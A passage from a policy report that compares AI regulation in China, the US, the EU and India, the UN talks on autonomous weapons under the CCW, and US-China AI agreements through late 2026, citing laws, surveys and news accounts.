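The last set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. A company therefore can't comply just by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, because the chatbot also has to give acceptable answers. CSET's editors doubt how far officials can enforce the more demanding parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

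In the United States, by contrast, the First Amendment stops the government from banning most political speech, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds. The government does set standards for the AI it buys. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, though companies remain free to sell other models to other customers. The administration's action plan also directed CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party positions.

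The EU does not prescribe political answers either, but it is more concerned than Washington about manipulation. Its law bans AI that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It classifies systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, with exceptions for works such as satire. European lawmakers feel obliged to justify even narrow limits on content. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, acknowledges that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and explains why it is proportionate. China's measures contain no comparable justification for their much broader limits.

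India falls between these positions. In March 2024, after Google's chatbot gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered officials, the government told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models. It dropped the demand within two weeks. It still has broad powers to block online content to protect sovereignty or public order, and in February 2026 it began requiring labels on AI-generated material.

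The jurisdictions still forbid some of the same things. The EU bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, citing dignity and the safety of women and children. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban is set to take effect on 2 December 2026. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such pictures. China's measures forbid obscene content and the misuse of someone's image. But this is an easy case, because none of these governments loses any power by imposing these restrictions.

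### Risks from frontier models

The four governments express similar concerns about the dangers of frontier models but impose very different duties. Only the EU has binding, jurisdiction-wide duties aimed at these models. They apply to models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* defines as risks from the most capable models that could spread widely and harm health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The law presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies must tell the European Commission when they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that describes how to do this.

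Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order corrections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The main US federal instrument is narrower and formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs officials to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order rules out basing mandatory licences on this scheme. Its stated grounds are national security and American dominance in AI, and it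 does not mention loss of control. State law goes further. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Beijing describes such dangers most fully in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) discuss in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The framework warns that AI could give terrorists knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It proposes leaving dangerous material out of training data and fitting systems with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. In a commentary that China Daily reported, the Shanghai researcher Wang Yingchun said the framework protects the long-term survival of humanity, among other things.

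But the framework is guidance. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, but they point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding rules. The national standard supports this reading, since its list of 31 risks includes harming the national image but not losing control of a model. The framework seems to be aimed mainly at Chinese officials and companies, so it is better evidence of what Beijing worries about than a speech to foreigners would be.

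India has set up an AI safety institute and relies mostly on voluntary measures by companies. Its guidelines focus more on harms such as deepfakes and discrimination than on catastrophic risks.

None of these governments defends a right to build AI that nobody can control. They mostly disagree about how much to demand of companies and how soon, which depends heavily on cost and on what competitors are doing. Ethical differences are therefore less likely to block limits on frontier models than to block limits on surveillance or censorship.

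### Shared words and shared meaning

The standard evidence for a global consensus on AI ethics is *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), which surveyed 84 sets of principles from governments, companies and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6.

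The survey also found, though this gets less attention, that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The survey also counted what organisations published, not what they did. It shows that these organisations use the same vocabulary, but it offers much less evidence on whether China and the West agree.

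The meaning of "safety" varies widely across the four jurisdictions' laws. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security. The English title of China's national standard uses "security", while CSET's translation uses "safety" for most of the text. A Chinese official and an American engineer could both sign a statement on "AI safety", with the official taking the term to include preventing subversive content.

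The US and Chinese governments also both want AI to be accurate, but they judge accuracy by different standards. The US government wants the models it buys to be truth-seeking and free of ideology, while China's standard calls for companies to make answers conform to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". "Bias" also means different things in different jurisdictions. European lawmakers use it to mean discrimination against groups of people, and they now let companies process sensitive personal data to detect it. The American action plan treats ideological slant as the bias to worry about, and calls for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk.

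China's framework says that humans should keep the final decision-making authority, which is close to what Western documents say. But Sheehan and Singer describe the underlying fear as AI escaping human control, "and therefore the party's", and an American who wants humans in charge would not accept that human control means party control. This difference in meaning may do little harm when the concern is an AI system escaping everyone's control, since that would alarm both sides. It would matter far more in a rule about who gets to direct a system that works as intended.

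### What people think

Governments' positions are a poor guide to what their citizens believe. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) is the most famous attempt to measure moral differences between populations. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which randomly varied nine features, such as people's ages, how many there were, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

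They collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People on the whole preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan;
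- a Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries and some with French influence.

The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. The Southern cluster had a stronger preference for saving women and a weaker one for saving humans over pets. Some differences correlated with institutions and wealth. For example, respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed the street illegally.

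These results are easy to overstate, because the clusters differed mostly in how strongly they held a preference and much less in its direction. The respondents had chosen to play an online game, and those who gave personal details were disproportionately young, male and well educated. The dilemmas also specified who would die, which is uncertain in real crashes. Bigman and Gray (2020) made a more serious criticism in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. The original experiment forced people to choose between lives, but when Bigman and Gray let participants treat everyone equally, most did so for features such as sex and social status. Some of the apparent national differences may therefore concern a question that many respondents would rather not have answered. The dilemmas also had nothing to do with surveillance, censorship or weapons, so they are weak evidence about what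 states would accept in a treaty.

Surveys about AI itself find larger differences in attitude. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, against 39% of Americans. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, though not China. Across those countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. In the United States, half were more concerned. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, while 89% of Indians trusted their own government.

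Public demand for rules varies less. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China, India and the United States, and about 70% thought that AI needed regulation. In the United States, public opinion differs sharply from government policy. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, but that same year the federal government told its agencies to remove such rules.

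Polls in China need to be read with more caution, because online panels tend to miss poorer and rural people and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology the Party promotes. General support for "regulation" also hides disagreements over what the word means. Still, the surveys give little reason to think public opinion would stop the American or Chinese government from accepting safety limits.

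### Regulatory competition

Governments also adjust their rules in response to one another. Economists call this regulatory competition when the aim is to attract business, keep domestic companies ahead or shape markets abroad. Such competition can raise or lower standards.

Strict rules sometimes spread without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because the EU is the usual example. A company applies the EU's rules worldwide when the European market is too big to give up and one version of a product is cheaper than two. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected this to happen with parts of the AI Act. Governments can also copy the law directly. South Korea's AI act, in force since January 2026, puts heavier duties on high-impact uses, as the EU's does.

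How far a rule spreads depends on whether companies can offer different versions of their product in different places. A lab tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities once, and a safeguard that it trains into the model works in the United States as well as in Europe. But a maker of live facial recognition can sell it to police in other countries without selling it to police in Europe. Markets are therefore least likely to spread Europe's bans on certain uses, which are the rules that express its values most clearly. Companies can also hold a product back from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its models.

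Competition pushed in the other direction in Washington in 2026. In May Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his June order. According to PBS, he said that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release to other partners, according to a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30. The wish to keep the lead shortened the testing period, though nobody had to change their mind about whether dangerous models deserve testing.

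China made a similar choice earlier. The April 2023 draft of its generative AI measures required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate. The final text asks for "effective measures" to improve the data's truth and accuracy. Officials kept the political limits but relaxed some of the demands companies would have found hardest to meet.

The EU's changes of July 2026 are the most instructive case, because the EU had presented itself as the world's standard-setter. The amendment delayed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. It also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning, and gave smaller companies more relief. The law's preamble gives practical reasons for the delay, namely that the technical standards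 companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would oversee those companies. It also mentions competitiveness, which politicians stressed.

Critics disagree about how much changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the AI Act overregulates, and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because Brussels has only given itself more time. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents them as helping companies while leaving the law's main provisions in place. The delay does affect anyone whom a high-risk system treats unfairly before December 2027. But the EU repealed none of its bans and added new ones, on nudification apps and AI-generated child abuse material. It also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over systems built on large models.

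The EU's power to enforce its duties on frontier models took effect on schedule in August 2026, even though it postponed other duties. The frontier duties fall mostly on American companies, while the postponed ones would have burdened many European manufacturers, employers and banks. Lawmakers may have judged the frontier risks more urgent, but they may also have been protecting domestic industry. If so, an international rule that bound foreign competitors equally would remove much of their reason to delay.

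## What have talks on autonomous weapons achieved?

Most civilian rules on AI do not apply to armed forces, so limits on autonomous weapons have depended on national military rules and on talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China. The talks began in 2014 and are the longest-running test of whether states with different military ethics can agree on limits to AI.

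After twelve years of talks, the parties have not agreed to ban any weapon, but they agree that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. In November 2026 they also agreed to draft an "instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

### One weapon under four sets of rules

The official positions are easier to compare when applied to a single weapon. A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose a soldier launches one towards a road behind enemy lines. It circles for half an hour looking for armoured vehicles, then dives on the first one it recognises. The soldier can call it off until it dives, but does not choose the vehicle or approve the attack.

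Under American rules this munition is an autonomous weapon, because the soldier does not choose the target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, does not ban such weapons. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), it aims for the people who order and carry out attacks to use "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats told the CCW in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible word and that judgement need not mean manual control. A commander who knows the road, the enemy and the munition's limits may have exercised enough judgement by ordering the launch. The weapon would still need testing and senior officials' approval before the army could field it.

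In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave unacceptable weapons five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the definition covers only weapons that hardly any general would want. It would not cover a loitering munition that looks only for armoured vehicles and that a soldier can recall, even though that weapon is lethal.

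Russia sees no need for a special rule because it argues that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A loitering munition, like an artillery shell, would be lawful on an empty road and might be unlawful in a crowded town. Russia's own definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes ordnance, so it could argue that a loitering munition does not count.

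The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. It would limit the types of target, area, duration and number of attacks for other autonomous weapons, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision.

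| Position | May the army use the munition? | What would make it unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes, after testing and senior approval | Commanders could not exercise appropriate judgement |
| China | Yes | Nobody could stop it, it attacked indiscriminately and it changed its own behaviour |
| Russia | Yes, within existing law | A use that broke existing law |
| ICRC | Yes, within set limits | It behaved unpredictably or hunted people |

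All four would let the army use this weapon against tanks on an empty road. If it targeted individual soldiers instead, the ICRC would ban it outright, while the other three would apply much the same tests as before. The ethical disagreement is therefore narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. It is mainly about whether software may ever choose a person to kill, and how much a commander must know beforehand about what the weapon will do.

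### What the experts agreed, and what they deleted

The parties gave the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 it produced eleven guiding principles, which confirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let states that wanted a treaty and states that did not take part in the same talks. The mandate, reproduced in CCW (2025), required the group to work by consensus and preferably to finish before the end of 2025.

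The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft called the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included a warning that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. It proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The phrase combined "judgment", the word Washington prefers, with "control", the word most treaty supporters use. In September 2025, 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

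Some supporters worried that the search for agreement would strip the text of substance. The peace organisation WILPF recorded Belgium's warning against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". Much of what Belgium feared happened on the last day of the final session, in September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that American and Russian diplomats had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. They also removed the requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably" and that users consider ethics.

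The rewriting took about 15 hours, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). The meeting was closed to cameras and campaigners. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, adds that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had. It also says that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Post relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, so its account of who pushed for what comes largely from participants who disliked the result.

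The text that the group adopted on 4 September still has some content. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account. The text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but not cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the timing. The loitering munition is covered because the soldier decides neither the specific target nor the timing. Under the text, states should use such weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, area, duration and scale of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

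These points overlap a good deal with the ICRC's proposed restrictions. But the ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law and had failed to agree on any prohibition or restriction. It noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons was left out of the final text despite wide support. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* states that international forums have no agreed definition of these weapons. That is now slightly out of date, since 128 states have accepted a working description, though they have not accepted any particular consequence for weapons that meet it.

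### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the parties had to use their five-yearly review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to decide what would come next. They had several proposals to consider.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol, with a draft within a year. Three of the seven are EU members, and Norway also called for a strong mandate covering "prohibitions and regulations", but there was no single European plan. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding text over five years. It argued that governments could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger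 to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia preferred open-ended discussion to any negotiation.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
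| Adopted | Instrument, legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

On 29 October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could also mean a non-binding text, so the vote is weaker evidence of support for a treaty than it looks.

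Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favor of binding rules. Stop Killer Robots used the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news service Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The dispute was partly about when the EU could speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

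*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate shrank. Løvold's newsletter clearly favours a treaty, and he relies partly on unnamed delegates, but the sequence of events he describes is consistent with the final document.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" stood as an alternative to "negotiate".
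3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.
4. During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about two in the morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

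Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations in any form.

The experts will now meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027. They must specify how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, consider whether the law needs developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss have a point, since the experts were previously asked only for elements of an instrument and are now asked for the instrument itself. But the experts also adopt their report by consensus, so any state that objects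 to the word "binding" can block it again in 2028.

### How much consensus explains

Consensus gives every state a veto, but the veto is worth more to some states than to others. If the conference had agreed on nothing, the experts' mandate would have lapsed and the law would have stayed as it was. Russia says existing law is good enough, so it had little to lose. States that wanted new rules would have lost twelve years of work and the only forum where the major military powers discuss them. That probably explains why the majority made nearly all the concessions during the last night.

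The consensus rule also constrained the United States. It got neither the five years it wanted nor an explicit statement that the text would be non-binding, because supporters of a treaty could block both. Requiring consensus therefore tends to keep a text ambiguous as well as weaken it.

The consensus rule is not the only obstacle, because forums without a veto have done no better with the major powers. The REAIM summits, for example, produce voluntary statements that any government can endorse or ignore. More than 50 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first statement in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending had signed by the close, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The number later rose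 to about 45.

Meanwhile, the statements became more specific, going from a general call for responsible use in 2023 to a list of twenty principles in 2026. That may have put off some governments, though doubts about relations between the United States and its allies also played a part. No country could veto the statements, but Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. They wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while rivals raced ahead.

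The United States launched its own alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the 2023 summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. They promise, among other things, to review the legality of their systems, test them throughout their life, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is non-binding and has no means of verification. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out. Much of the rest was already American policy, so the United States had to change little while encouraging its allies to adopt similar practices. The declaration shows that states can agree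 quickly on good practice when the agreement contains no prohibitions and does not include their main rivals.

### Ethics or military interest?

The deadlock is partly ethical. The ICRC and many governments think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even in a lawful and accurate attack, because this treats a human life as a data point. The United States focuses mainly on results and argues that using an autonomous weapon may be more humane if it hits fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would. Better inspections would not settle this disagreement, and more evidence about civilian casualties would settle only part of it.

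But ethics is a poor explanation of who voted with whom. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea have very different political systems and official values, but all five have recently fought a war or helped an ally fight one. Many of the 163 states that voted yes do not build these weapons and would give up little by renouncing them, so their votes are not very strong evidence of ethical conviction.

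The September deletions are more revealing, because the United States and Russia removed predictability from the text, which no military ethic opposes. Leaving out a ban on weapons that target people would have been a natural compromise between different moral views. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that the Pentagon's own directive has rules meant to ensure that weapons "function as expected and intended", that their use has geographical limits and that operators can stop them. In Geneva, the United States was therefore resisting requirements close to those it already applied at home.

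The United States may have wanted to avoid international wording that could restrict its policy on autonomous weapons while it was rewriting that policy. On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and by late September it had not published a new version. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. Senators from both parties want more limits. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels. American military ethics are therefore less settled than the American position in Geneva suggests.

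Militaries have clear reasons to want autonomous weapons. An operator who must approve each attack needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. One person can also approve only so many attacks an hour, a problem for the Pentagon, which wants millions of drones. Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

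A requirement for human review of targets would also affect systems that are not autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported, according to InternetUA, that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. People may still decide on each strike in such a campaign, but having to review every target properly would slow it down.

Distrust matters too, because a drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could switch between them with a software update. A commander who expects the enemy to do this will want the same option. But in Geneva, the United States and Russia mainly argued that new law was unnecessary or too rigid, rather than that others would cheat. South Korea's East Asia Institute, in an analysis quoted by 凤凰网, blames American scepticism about international oversight, Russian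 suspicion of Western-led norms, and the two countries' common interest as nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council.

Military interest therefore seems to account for most of the deadlock. Ethical disagreement explains why a ban on weapons that target people would be hard even among friendly states, but not why states could not agree to negotiate over weapons whose behavior nobody can predict.

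China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defines these weapons so narrowly, by five characteristics, that such a ban would require it to give up little. It abstained in October, which let it avoid making a commitment without being blamed for blocking one. If a binding text used the experts' broader description instead, China would have to reveal how much it is willing to give up.

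### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty could pursue it outside the CCW. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, and a group of willing states can negotiate on its own, as one did for the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will now have to go elsewhere. They could then adopt the ICRC's two bans without trading them away line by line in late-night negotiations.

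The case for a treaty that some states refuse to join is that it can still affect those states. It can make a weapon disreputable, discourage banks and suppliers, and complicate joint operations between members and non-members. The opponents' behaviour gives this argument some support. Even a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Instead they worked hard to stop the negotiations, which suggests that they expected a treaty to put pressure on them anyway. Public opinion might add to that pressure. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported one.

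日本時事新聞 presents the opposing case from Japan's point of view. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a treaty without them would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unrestricted. In 2024 the Japanese government asked for effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and wanted states with advanced technology to take part. The worry has some basis, since several European states have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. A separate treaty could also give the major powers an excuse to abandon the CCW.

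The CCW's best precedent for patience is its 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which its parties adopted before any army had used them in war. By May 2026, 111 states had accepted that protocol. But armies had not come to depend on blinding lasers, whereas attack drones with growing autonomy are already in use in several wars. Each year of delay therefore makes a ban harder to accept for the states that would have to give up military capabilities.

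How much a treaty would restrict its members' armed forces depends on what it forbids. Under rules like the ICRC's, Japan could still use the loitering munition against tanks or landing craft if it limited the area and time. It would have to give up weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour it could not predict, though a careful army already has reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons. The security argument against joining is therefore weaker than it first appears for such members, but it remains serious for a country that expects to face large numbers of infantry with few soldiers of its own.

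A treaty of this kind would not slow the competition between the United States, China and Russia in the near term, because none of them would be in it. It could still settle what the rules mean for everyone else and give the three a standard to adopt later. States can draft a text elsewhere while attending the Geneva sessions in 2027 and 2028, so they need not wait for the CCW to fail again. A credible alternative would also strengthen the majority's bargaining position in Geneva, because those states would have less to lose the next time Russia or the United States threatened to block a mandate.

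## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The US government also reports an understanding that humans will stay involved in military decisions, but China does not appear to have confirmed this. None of these commitments is binding or limits what either country may build.

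### The nuclear statement of 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). This was a political statement and included no means of verification.

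The commitment covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still detect a supposed missile attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree or refuse. The commitment does not cover conventional weapons. It also required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted to give that decision to a machine. Two very different political systems could accept the same rule because either leader would lose power by letting a machine decide.

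The talks then stopped. After Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025, officials never scheduled a second round.

### Beijing and the July talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two leaders agreed to launch government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, but neither side gave a full agenda. Trump said the leaders had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to represent the United States, wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

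Fudan University points out that this shifted the subject from the two states' own conduct to a threat they share. Agreement became easier because neither had to give anything up, but the protocol would not limit military competition or the race between labs. Bessent also told Reuters that the United States would put its own values into AI best practices and "roll those out to the world". China can help keep hacking tools from criminals without sharing American values, but it has much less reason to help spread those values.

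Little is public about the talks in July. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended distillation at the talks, which do not seem to have produced a published agreement. In a September briefing carried by the financial news site 华尔街见闻, China's commerce ministry described a later meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, so Beijing apparently did not count the July talks as a round of that dialogue.

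### Two texts from Washington

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led that later meeting, which took place in New York just before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Both men are senior enough to get a leader's attention quickly, but they also run the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the work on AI.

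After the visit, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
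| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House reported that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. Readers who take the term in its usual sense, though, might think the American text applies only to machines far more capable than people. The difference is small, but it shows that the two governments cannot be relied on to describe a one-paragraph agreement in the same way.

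Neither text defines an incident or sets any limit on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement as item seven. According to the same document, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could be as important as the AI channel if an incident involves weapons.

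The Trump administration did not want the agreement to go further. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump's objection is about American interests, so better terms might satisfy him. Kratsios also objects to international control in principle, and that would be harder to resolve by negotiation.

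It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. No public report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. The governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. If neither happened, the governments missed the only deadline in the agreement.

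### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

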